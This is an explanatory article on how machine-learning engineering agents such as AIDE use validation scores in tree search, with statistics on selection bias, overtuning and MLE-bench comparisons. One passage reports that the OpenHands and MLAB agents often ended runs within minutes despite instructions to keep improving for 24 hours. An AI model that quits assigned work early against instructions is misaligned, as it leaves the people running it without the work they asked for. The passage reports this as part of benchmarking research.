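# Tree search and feedback-driven refinement in machine-learning engineering agents: how validation scores are used and where they mislead

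## How an agent builds a model and what its validation score is for

A machine-learning engineering agent (MLE agent) is a system in which a language model builds and improves other machine-learning models. The agent gets a dataset, a written description of the task and a metric, and must return predictions for cases whose answers it has never seen. It writes a complete program, runs it, reads the output and writes another. In most systems, an outer program called the harness calls the language model, executes the code and keeps the records. In others, a coding agent (a model that reads and writes files and runs commands itself) does nearly all of this within one session.

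Many harnesses search through a collection of programs, often linked as a tree, and use a single number for each program, its validation score, to decide which to develop further. Other systems put more weight on diagnosis and have the model read logs, error messages and code before it decides what to change. Researchers disagree about which approach works better and how far the validation score can be trusted. These questions are hard to separate because a misleading score will make even a good search method look bad.

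### One task, two scripts

A phone company, for example, has a table of 10,000 past customers. Each row gives a customer's age, contract type, monthly spend and number of complaints, and the last column records whether the customer left within a year. The company wants to predict how likely each of 5,000 other customers is to leave. The metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen customer who left above a randomly chosen customer who stayed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

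The agent's first script turns the contract types into numbers, fits a logistic regression to 8,000 of the rows and predicts the answers for the remaining 2,000. The true answers for those 2,000 are in the table, so the script can compute the AUROC of its predictions, say 0.80. The agent then writes a second script, which replaces the regression with gradient-boosted trees (a method that adds up many small decision trees) and adds a column for complaints per month. This script's AUROC is 0.83. Each script, together with its outputs, is a candidate solution.

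The 8,000 rows are the training data, the 2,000 are the validation data, and the 5,000 customers whose answers the agent never sees are the test data. The agent may check the validation score after every attempt. The submission is judged by its test score, which is computed once, at the end.

The score from a single split of this kind depends on which 2,000 rows were held out. Cross-validation reduces that dependence. The script divides the labelled rows into, say, five parts (folds), trains five times with a different fold held back each time, and averages the five scores. Every labelled row then serves once as validation data. This requires five training runs instead of one, which is a problem when a single run takes hours.

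Kaggle, which hosts the best-known machine-learning competitions, often lets human participants submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that most of this research uses, instead gives agents a format checker, which checks whether a submission file is valid but returns no score. To estimate how good its model is, an agent must therefore hold back some labelled rows from training as a validation split, and it decides how many and which.

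This freedom can make scores hard to compare. If one script validates on a random fifth of the customers and another on the most recent fifth, a 0.83 from the first and a 0.82 from the second are little evidence that the first script is better. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) suggests this as a possible reason why choosing among independent runs by validation score loses performance, but does not test it.

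### Three jobs for one number

During a run, the agent uses the validation score to guide the search, pick the final submission and help decide what to change. An error in the score harms each of these uses differently.

Suppose a harness holds ten candidates and must choose one to work on next. The rule it uses to choose is its search policy. A greedy policy picks the candidate with the best validation score. If that score overstates the candidate's quality, the run wastes an attempt, but the other nine candidates are still there and a later step can return to them.

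An agent cannot recover in this way from choosing the wrong final submission. Chan and colleagues ran AIDE, an early tree-search harness, with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 100 hours per competition, and every hour they graded the attempt AIDE currently rated best. The number of medals rose over the whole run but fell at some points. They attributed the drops to AIDE's imperfect method of choosing its best attempt, which had replaced a program good enough for a medal with a worse one.

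The score gives the agent little information. In the customer example, the rise from 0.80 to 0.83 suggests that the revision helped. But the revision introduced both trees and a new column, and the agent can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

An error that adds 0.05 to every candidate's score doesn't affect a greedy search or the final choice, because the ranking stays the same, but an error of 0.02 in only one candidate's score can change both. The search and the final choice can also use separate rows. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) set aside a tenth of the labelled data to guide the search and another tenth to choose the final submission, and hid both sets of labels from its agents.

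### What a log adds

Scalar feedback is a single number returned for a candidate. Rich feedback is everything else a run produces (logs, error traces, training curves, differences between versions of the code, written analysis), whether or not the number is included. Suppose the agent's third script trains a small neural network on the customer table with five-fold cross-validation and produces the following log.

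```
fold 1   AUROC 0.86
fold 2   AUROC 0.85
fold 3   AUROC 0.87
fold 4   epoch 3: loss = nan, predictions set to 0.5
fold 4   AUROC 0.50
fold 5   AUROC 0.86
mean     AUROC 0.788
```

A harness that keeps only the last line records 0.788, ranks the network below both earlier scripts and probably never returns to it. The log shows that training broke down in fold 4. The loss became "nan" (not a number), and the script filled in the same probability for every customer, which scores exactly the same as guessing. The other four folds average 0.86. A lower learning rate, the size of the step by which training adjusts the network, would likely fix this and takes a one-line change. The comparison with the second script's 0.83 is rough because that script used a different split, but the network is clearly worth another attempt.

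Real systems differ in how much of this reaches the model. In the simplest set-up that Brilliantov and colleagues tested, the model can only write text and cannot run anything. When a script fails, the harness sends back the reason for the failure, a shortened copy of the program's output and errors, a summary of hardware use, and a note on whether the system killed the process for using too much memory. The agents of Hambardzumyan and colleagues can run commands themselves, see the error trace as it happens, and try a fix before they submit a candidate.

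More text does not always help an agent. Chan and colleagues found that MLAB, a general-purpose harness, often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. A log also helps only if the model reads it correctly, whereas a harness can rank scores with a simple numerical comparison.

### MLE-bench

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI started with 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions, excluded those organised by community members, screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75. The tasks include classifying images, text and sound, and predicting from tables. The team graded each task by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. Of the 75 tasks, 22 are Low (under two hours), 38 Medium (two to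 ten hours) and 15 High (more than ten hours).

Kaggle often keeps its test labels private even after a competition ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues split a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and hid its labels from the agent. The resulting datasets vary widely in size. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists 800,000 training rows and 100,000 test rows for one task on tabular data, and 258 training recordings and 64 test recordings for a task on bird song. An agent that holds back a fifth of the bird song training recordings for validation judges its models on about 52 recordings. The original competition for a task on kidney images had eight labelled images, and three of them became the test set.

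The grader places the agent's test score on the competition's private leaderboard, the one that decided the human contest, and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the competition | Lowest place for gold | Lowest place for silver | Lowest place for bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | top 10% | top 20% | top 40% |
| 100 to 249 | 10th | top 20% | top 40% |
| 250 to 999 | 10th, plus one place for every 500 teams | 50th | 100th |
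| At least 1,000 | 10th, plus one place for every 500 teams | top 5% | top 10% |

The main metric is the medal rate, the share of runs that earn at least a bronze medal. In 2024 the best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview model running in AIDE, reached 16.9%.

Percentile rank is the main alternative. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compute it as

P = 100 × (N − R) / (N − 1),

where N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the agent's place, with 1 the best. Brilliantov and colleagues use the share of human entries that score worse than the agent, and *MLEvolve* (2026) calls nearly the same thing the "beat ratio". The two measures can disagree sharply. A place of 100th among 300 entries earns a bronze at a percentile rank of 66.9, while 101st among 1,001 earns nothing at 90.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer the percentile because it moves smoothly and does not jump at a medal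 boundary. It has a weakness of its own on crowded leaderboards. In three of the Low tasks, according to the notes in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository, very little separates the top score from the median, so a tiny change in the model can move it past a large part of the field.

A medal on MLE-bench is also not quite equivalent to a Kaggle medal, because the test sets are new and agents have tools that the original competitors lacked. *KompeteAI* (2025) compared the medals that several agents won on the benchmark with their results on the real leaderboards and found a substantial gap.

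By convention, a run lasts 24 hours on a machine with one Nvidia A10 graphics processor (GPU), and researchers repeat it with at least three random seeds. One pass over all 75 tasks takes 1,800 GPU hours, which is why smaller versions exist. The Lite subset consists of the 22 Low tasks. A 30-task subset comes from the GPT-5 system card (2025), for which OpenAI chose "30 of the most interesting and diverse competitions" among those under 50 gigabytes and under ten hours. It contains 5 Low, 20 Medium and 5 High tasks.

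### Why results rarely line up

Scores on the public leaderboard depend on the choice of tasks, the model and the running time. AIDE with o1-preview scores 35.9% on Lite and 17.1% on the full set. With GPT-4o in the same harness, the full-set score drops to 8.6%. Another system, PiEvolve, has one entry at 52.0% after 12 hours and another at 61.3% after 24 hours. Comparing one paper's Lite result with another's full-set result, or a 2024 model's result with a 2026 model's, therefore reveals almost nothing about the two harnesses.

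The effect of hardware is harder to judge. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give their system eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 24 on the A10. The extra hardware should help a lot if the agent uses it, but when Chan and colleagues gave AIDE with GPT-4o no GPU, one GPU or two, the medal rate barely changed. In the logs they read, the agent never tried to use the second GPU.

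Even the set of 30 tasks varies. Brilliantov and colleagues replaced one task for licensing reasons and repaired four others for their main comparison. Three of those four had test answers leaked into files the agent could read, and the fourth lacked data it needed. OpenAI knows about these faults but has postponed the repairs so that older leaderboard entries stay valid.

Brilliantov and colleagues add that published results seldom rest on more than three seeds, and the margin between two systems can be smaller than the spread between runs of one system. *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its results with the public leaderboard, because those entries used different run conventions. The most useful comparisons, of which there are few, hold the model, hardware, hours and task files fixed.

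### Two gaps, often under one name

Suppose the agent in the customer example finishes with two candidates, and an experimenter who holds the test labels grades both.

| Candidate | Validation score | Test score | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.01 |

A candidate's generalization gap is its validation score minus its test score, which is 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B. The selection gap is the test score lost by choosing a candidate by validation score instead of test score. The harness submits A because it has the higher validation score, and gets a test score of 0.82. Oracle selection, which picks by test score and is possible only in an experiment, would submit B and get 0.84, so the selection gap is 0.02.

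If B's test score fell to 0.81, both candidates would have a generalization gap of 0.04. The average gap would be larger than before, but the selection gap would be zero because A would now be the right choice. An agent can therefore choose the best program even when its validation scores are far too optimistic.

Papers do not clearly separate the generalization gap from the loss from selection. Hambardzumyan and colleagues define the generalization gap as the divergence between the validation metric and the test metric, which matches the usage here, but the evidence they cite for it is a loss from selection. It comes from oracle experiments in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), where choosing the final submission by test score raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Brilliantov and colleagues report a "selection gap" in percentile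 points and elsewhere call the same quantity the "validation gap". They also point out that noise makes part of this gap unavoidable. The test set is finite too, so the candidate that scores highest on it has usually had some luck.

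## Before agents: what statistics said about reusing validation data

Luck affects validation scores in the same way. Suppose the phone company has 100 classifiers, each of which would be right about exactly 80% of all customers, so that it makes no difference which one the company picks. It measures the accuracy of each on the same 2,000 validation customers. Each score is an average of 2,000 right-or-wrong results, and its standard error (the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy) is

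s = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.009.

Most of the scores will therefore lie between 0.78 and 0.82, but the company picks the highest. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the highest of N scores lies on average m standard errors above the true accuracy, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 100 draws, m is about 2.51, so the expected best score is about 0.822. The chosen classifier will still classify only 80% of new customers correctly.

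The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, since m rises only from 1.54 for ten draws to 3.24 for 1,000. It is more sensitive to the amount of validation data, and four times as many customers would halve s and therefore the excess.

It is also unrealistic to assume that the classifiers make independent mistakes, because classifiers trained on the same rows tend to get the same customers wrong. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the error in each score is the sum of a part shared by all the scores and a separate part with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ). The shared part moves all 100 scores up or down together and averages out to zero, so only the separate part inflates the winner's expected score. The excess becomes m·s·√(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 2.2 percentage points to about 0.7.

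### When the candidates really differ

Usually some candidates are better than others. Suppose their true accuracies vary around an average with standard deviation t, the noise in their scores has standard deviation s, and both follow normal distributions. Of any lead that a candidate shows over the average, a share of t²/(t² + s²) is real in expectation and the rest is luck. The highest of N scores leads the average by m·√(t² + s²). Multiplying the two gives

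expected true advantage of the chosen candidate = m · t² / √(t² + s²).

The table uses t = 1 percentage point and s = 0.9 points. All leads are over the average candidate, in percentage points.

| Candidates | Winner's lead in validation score | Winner's true lead | True lead of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

Going from ten candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the winner's generalization gap, from 1 point to 2, and doubles the selection gap, from 0.4 to 0.8. Yet the company ends up with a better classifier. In this model, adding candidates never lowers the winner's true performance on average, because m only rises with N. If an agent's test score falls as its run goes on, the cause must be something the model leaves out.

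Bugs are one possible cause. Suppose 1% of programs contain a fault that produces a perfect validation score, for instance because the inputs include the answer column. If any such program is present, it always wins. The chance of at least one is 10% among ten programs, 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) among 100, and close to 100% among 1,000. If the faulty programs are of average true quality, a longer search now does harm, even though 99% of the scores are as trustworthy as before. The winner's expected true lead falls from 1.0 point with ten programs to 0.7 with 100 and almost nothing with 1,000.

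### Overfitting the selection criterion

Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that a decline can also happen without any bug. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases each from a known distribution, which let them compute a model's true error. On each dataset they tuned a classifier's hyperparameters (the settings that training does not learn) to minimise its four-fold cross-validation error. On average, that error kept falling throughout the tuning, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

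The formula above does not cover this case because it assumes that candidates are random draws from a fixed pool. Cawley and Talbot's optimiser instead moved step by step in whatever direction lowered the cross-validation error. Early steps were mostly real improvements. Once those had run out, the optimiser kept lowering the error by fitting chance features of the 64 cases.

They also compared a simple and a flexible version of one classifier on thirteen benchmark datasets. The simple version has one scale setting for all input columns, and the flexible version has one per column. The flexible version can always reproduce the simple one, so its best settings cannot be worse. Even so, the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets. On the heart dataset, with 170 training cases and 13 columns, the flexible version did better on the selection criterion (37.0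 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). The flexible version was significantly better on only one dataset, which had 1,300 training cases.

Cawley and Talbot blame the variance of the criterion. A criterion that is right on average can still rank candidates wrongly if it varies a lot from sample to sample. When they selected settings on validation sets of 64 cases, the resulting models ranged from badly underfitted to badly overfitted, depending on which cases they drew. With 256 cases, the selected settings were much closer to the true optimum.

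The same effect can distort published comparisons. Some researchers tune a model once on all their data and then split the data to estimate its error. On the thirteen datasets, this practice understated the error by up to 1.2 points, and the bias was often as large as the usual difference between competing algorithms.

### Fixed candidates and adaptive ones

How wrong can the scores be when one validation set serves many candidates? For a single classifier, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its score on n cases differs from its true accuracy by more than ε to at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). For k classifiers, the probability that at least one score is that far off cannot exceed the sum of the k separate probabilities. This step is the union bound, and it gives

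probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

The error to allow for therefore grows only as √(log k / n). With 2,000 cases and 95% confidence, it is 3.0 percentage points for one classifier, 4.6 for 100 and 5.7 for 10,000. The bound holds however correlated the classifiers are, so it is often far too loose.

It does require someone to fix all k classifiers before seeing any score. An agent instead reads each score before it writes the next program. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, constructed an extreme case to show how much this can matter. A participant in a competition with yes-or-no labels submits k lists of random guesses, keeps the lists that score at least one half, and then submits their majority vote. Each list it keeps agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight agreements.

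With 500 lists and 2,000 labels, the best single list would score about 53%, by the same reasoning as for the 100 classifiers. The majority vote would score about 61%. Both are right half the time on new cases. The error of this attack grows as √(k/n), much faster than √(log k / n).

The union bound over 500 lists does not cover the vote because the vote was not one of the 500. Covering it would require counting every vote the participant might have submitted if the scores had been different. Each list is either kept or dropped, so there are up to 2⁵⁰⁰ such votes. The logarithm of that number is proportional to k, so the bound no longer grows logarithmically with k.

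### Limiting what the validation data reveal

One remedy is to give participants less information. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It stores each participant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin η, the Ladder returns the new score, rounded; otherwise it returns the old best score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a participant can see at most about 1/η improvements, however many submissions they make. This keeps the number of possible feedback histories small enough for a union bound over all of them.

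The Ladder's worst-case error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than √(log k / n), even for classifiers fixed in advance. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every submission's score, and it weakens if one participant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

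Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin with a statistical test. Under the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, Kaggle's usual scoring quickly became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They then replayed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle, with a few changes among the top ten. That competition had seen little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm when the leaderboard is already reliable, but it can't show how much the Ladder helps when it isn't. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, later gave agents a version that returns a single bit per submission, and bounded the error of the best score by counting the possible sequences of bits.

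*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a more general tool, the reusable holdout. It is motivated by Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst picks the variables that look related to an outcome, fits a regression to them on the same data, and finds significant relationships even when every variable is pure noise.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the held-out data. For each model, it compares the average result on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the analyst gets the held-out average with a carefully chosen amount of random noise added. The analyst can check a number of models exponential in the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of checks that uncover overfitting is at most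 quadratic in that size.

That condition would cause problems for the pipelines that agents write. Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks often fit their training rows almost perfectly, so even a good model can score far higher on training data than on held-out data. Many ordinary candidates would therefore count against the allowance.

### What happened to heavily reused benchmarks

The majority-vote attack is a worst case, but image classification offers evidence about ordinary behaviour. Researchers had evaluated their models on the same few datasets for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they rebuilt the validation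 set, because most researchers had used it both to develop and to test their models.

Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. The pattern across models does not fit overfitting, though the drops alone might suggest it. If researchers had adapted their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old. Instead, each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the models hardly changed.

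Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the new ImageNet set, all correctly labeled, that differed in how readily annotators had matched the images to their class. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions. The experiment does not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on the new set by about the same amount, but such overfitting would not change the models' ranking.

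Kaggle offers a cleaner test, because it computes a competition's public and private leaderboards on two separate parts of one test set. If the split is random, the two parts are equally hard, and a much better score on the public part is due to either luck or overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

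They found little overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was usually within two points, and was negative about as often as positive. The five competitions with larger differences each had either a very small test set or a non-random split. One had 90 public test cases. Another had about 4,000 test cases, but these were brain recordings from only seven people, so the effective sample was much smaller. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effects were typically below one point. In several competitions, the most sensitive statistical test found more large differences than chance would produce, but with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

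There are two reasons to be careful about applying this result to MLE agents. First, Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, but some MLE-bench tasks leave an agent with about 50 validation cases. Second, they studied scores rather than ranks, because noise alone can change ranks a lot when many competitors have nearly equal scores. MLE-bench medals depend on ranks, so an agent could lose medals through errors that Roelofs and colleagues would have counted as negligible.

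One possible reason for so little overfitting, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people who only check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect using the Ladder on themselves. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found another reason, which is that models tend to get the same images right and wrong. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models of the same accuracy made their mistakes independently.

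At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. By the earlier formula, the best score is then inflated about two-thirds as much as it would be for independent models. With the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the ordinary union bound guarantees with 95% probability that 257,397 models all have scores within one point of their true accuracy. Mania and colleagues found that taking the models' similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

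Agreement was also high among models from automated searches. Twenty randomly chosen models from a search over neural-network designs for CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5% of images. Much of that agreement arises because two models with 96.8% accuracy are nearly always both right, and the correlation is again about 0.6. This similarity reduces the noise in comparisons between candidates, but it does not protect against a program that reports a false score.

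### Overtuning

All these studies concern the gap between a model's score and its true performance. Someone tuning a model has a more practical worry, that they discarded a better one earlier. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this overtuning. Hyperparameter optimisation is an automatic search over settings such as the learning rate or the depth of a tree. The incumbent is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the current incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent so far.

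Suppose a search has had three incumbents.

| Attempt | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Overtuning at attempt 40 is 0.18 − 0.17 = 0.01. To compare tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide this by the largest improvement in test error that the search has achieved so far over its first configuration, here 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04. The relative overtuning is 0.01 / 0.04 = 0.25, so the search has lost a quarter of its gain. They call overtuning severe when this ratio is above 1, which means the final choice is worse than the first configuration.

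Overtuning differs from both gaps in the previous section. The generalization gap, which Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting, is 0.02 at attempt 40. The selection gap, which they call test regret, compares the final choice with every attempt, including those that were never incumbents. If attempt 23 had a test error of 0.16 but a validation error too high to make it the incumbent, the selection gap would be 0.02 and overtuning would still be 0.01. Stopping the search earlier could lower the test error by at most the amount of overtuning.

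Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the records of seven large tuning studies, which had used random search or fixed grids of settings. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. About 10% had severe overtuning. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test error by less than 0.001, because dividing by a number close to zero would make the measure meaningless. The excluded runs include those in which the first configuration was the best incumbent, so any later change could only do harm. The 10% is therefore a share of the remaining runs, and the share of all runs that ended worse than they began could be higher or lower.

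One of the seven studies varied the conditions systematically, with 14,400 random-search runs of 500 configurations each on datasets of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 cases. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, but the effect levelled off. Using 5,000 cases instead of 500 cut the odds of any overtuning by about half. Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times cut them by nearly 40% compared with a single split. The type of model mattered more than dataset size or validation method. The odds for CatBoost, a popular form of gradient-boosted trees, were about five times those for a regularised linear model.

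The same data let us compare Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide which configuration to try next, with random search, which ignores them. The two Bayesian optimisers overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when they did, the relative loss was about a quarter smaller. One of them also ended with a significantly smaller selection gap. Adapting to validation scores therefore carried some risk, but on these tasks the better candidates it led to at least roughly made up for that risk.

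The generalization gap and the selection gap can move in opposite directions. Some runs drew a new random split for every configuration instead of reusing one. For single splits scored by AUROC, this increased the final generalization gap by about 0.05, but overtuning became rarer and the selection gap shrank by about 0.006. Someone who looked only at the difference between validation and test scores would have concluded that new splits made matters worse.

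The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to reserve a separate set of labelled cases for the final choice. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lévesque, which tuned support vector machines on 118 datasets and found that reserving such a set made the final models worse because it left less data for the search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues nevertheless reserved a tenth of the labelled data for this purpose in AIRA2. The effect of doing so depends on the task. In one MLE-bench task with 800,000 rows, setting aside 80,000 will hardly affect the search, but a tenth of the 258 bird song recordings provides only about 26 for choosing the final model.

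## 2024 to 2025: why agents came to search trees of programs

Tree search caught on because it made up for weaknesses in the language models of 2024. That year, agents often failed before they could overfit a validation set. The best harness that Chan and colleagues tested with GPT-4o produced a valid submission in only 55% of its MLE-bench runs.

The most basic weakness of a model answering a single prompt was that it could not run code. It could write a training script, but it could not find out that a library was missing or that a column contained text. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt et al., 2025) compared OpenAI's o1-preview alone with the same model inside the AIDE harness on the 22 Low tasks of MLE-bench. With the harness, the share of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%, and the medal rate rose from 7.6% to 36.4%.

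A harness can also run the code and add each result to one long conversation, but Jiang and colleagues point out that this eventually fills the context window. When Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with o1-preview, the model wrote about 200,000 tokens (word fragments) per competition. Its context window held 128,000 tokens, so its output alone would not have fit.

Single attempts were also unreliable. Chan and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k separate runs earns a medal. If w of n recorded runs in a competition earned one, then

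pass@k = 1 − (n − w choose k) / (n choose k).

When 3 of 36 runs earn a medal, pass@1 is 8% and pass@6 is 43%. When all the runs earn a medal or none do, extra runs change nothing. Across the 75 competitions, pass@k for GPT-4o in AIDE rose from 8.7% with one run to 17.0% with six, and for o1-preview from 16.9% with one to 34.1% with eight. Luck therefore played a large part in whether a run succeeded. But pass@k amounts to oracle selection, because it counts a medal in any of the k runs.

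These limits have since loosened, and by autumn 2026 researchers were comparing search harnesses with a single long coding session.

### How AIDE works

The company Weco AI released AIDE in April 2024. The open-source version, *AIDE ML*, drafts, debugs and tests code to maximise or minimise a metric the user chooses. It stores each script as a node in a tree, along with the plan behind the script and its score. Edges connect a script to its revised versions.

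AIDE has three operators: draft, debug and improve. To draft, the language model writes a short plan and then a complete Python program from scratch. To debug, it reads a broken script and its error trace and tries to repair the fault without changing the approach. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) records a run in which a script failed because it used a regression model that was not available on the machine, and the repair replaced it with a similar one. To improve, the model makes exactly one change to a working script, such as switching the optimiser. In the phone company example, AIDE would have introduced the boosted trees and the new column in separate scripts.

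AIDE's search policy is a short fixed rule, which Wang and colleagues set out as a flowchart. In their runs, AIDE first wrote five drafts, then decided at random at each later step whether to debug or improve. To debug, it picked a random broken script at the end of a branch, unless the branch was already too deep. To improve, it took the working script with the best validation score. If every script was broken, it wrote another draft. Chan and colleagues made AIDE debug whenever it could, instead of choosing at random.

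The model's prompt includes a small preview of the data, such as the number of rows and the column names, and a summary of past attempts instead of the full history. The summary gives each attempt's main idea, its score, any hyperparameters it tried and hints from its errors. To help produce this feedback, a second language model reads the plan, code and output after each run and writes a short analysis. AIDE uses this feedback when it writes code, but only a single number when it chooses which working script to improve.

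Jiang and colleagues justify this design by treating the validation score as a function that gives every script a fixed value, regardless of what the agent tried before. The search then only has to find the script with the highest value, and the model never needs the full history. But AIDE's scripts create their own validation splits, so the function can change from one script to the next. AIDE also submits whichever script has the highest score.

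### A run of six nodes

Suppose AIDE works on the customer table with a limit of three drafts, and debugs whenever it can. The scores are invented.

| Node | Operator | Parent | What the script does | Validation AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | draft | none | logistic regression | 0.800 |
| 2 | draft | none | gradient-boosted trees | 0.830 |
| 3 | draft | none | neural network | crashed |
| 4 | debug | 3 | turns contract types into numbers | 0.810 |
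| 5 | improve | 2 | adds complaints per month | 0.840 |
| 6 | improve | 5 | uses deeper trees | 0.835 |

After three drafts, AIDE repairs a broken script. The network now trains but scores lower than the boosted trees in node 2, so the first improvement starts from node 2. This produces node 5, which has the best score so far and becomes the parent of node 6. Because node 6 scores lower, node 7 would also start from node 5. If time ran out after node 6, AIDE would submit node 5.

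In this run, the greedy policy may also be passing over better programs. On 2,000 validation customers, a difference of 0.005 could easily be noise, so node 6 may be better than node 5. The neural network is a more serious case, because node 4 is only its first working version and might overtake the boosted trees after three or four changes. The policy will never make those changes while node 5 stays ahead. Node 5 may be a local optimum, a solution that no single change improves, although a better one exists elsewhere.

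Jiang and colleagues think this happened on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks on which the evaluator METR compared AIDE with human experts. AIDE with o1-preview led for the first six hours because it could test ideas much faster, but the experts eventually caught up. On one task, AIDE kept repeating small local patches instead of trying a new strategy. On another, where the goal was to write faster code for a graphics processor, it beat all nine experts, who had up to 64 hours.

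### The first comparison on MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three harnesses. Two of them, OpenHands and MLAB, are general-purpose and let the model call tools to read and edit files and run commands. The table gives the medal rates by difficulty.

| Harness with GPT-4o | Low | Medium | High | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 19.0% | 3.2% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| OpenHands | 11.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% |
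| MLAB | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Their main results table has slightly different totals (8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8%), but the order is the same. They ran o1-preview only in AIDE, so the other two harnesses have no o1-preview score to compare with its 16.9%.

AIDE and OpenHands produced valid submissions at nearly the same rate (54.9% and 52.0%), so most of AIDE's advantage must have come from submitting better models. The comparison can't show whether tree search was the reason, because it didn't include a harness that revised a single script for the same 24 hours. AIDE also kept prompting the language model until time ran out or it had 500 scripts, whereas OpenHands and MLAB often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving for the full 24 hours. AIDE's developers had also built it for Kaggle competitions.

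More time helped AIDE, but slowly. Its medal rate with GPT-4o was still only 11.8% at the end of the 100-hour runs.

The results also depended on the choice of tasks. On 16 competitions with tabular data, Jiang and colleagues found that AIDE with GPT-4 Turbo beat 51% of human entrants on average. A conventional automated tool, H2O AutoML, beat 35%, though it had only ten minutes to search. Chan and colleagues estimated that the models available when Weco AI announced AIDE would beat the median human in only about 10% of MLE-bench competitions.

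The harness still makes a big difference with newer models. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) found that the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. It concludes that harnesses alone do not give a model transferable skills, and proposes training the model itself instead.

### Monte Carlo tree search

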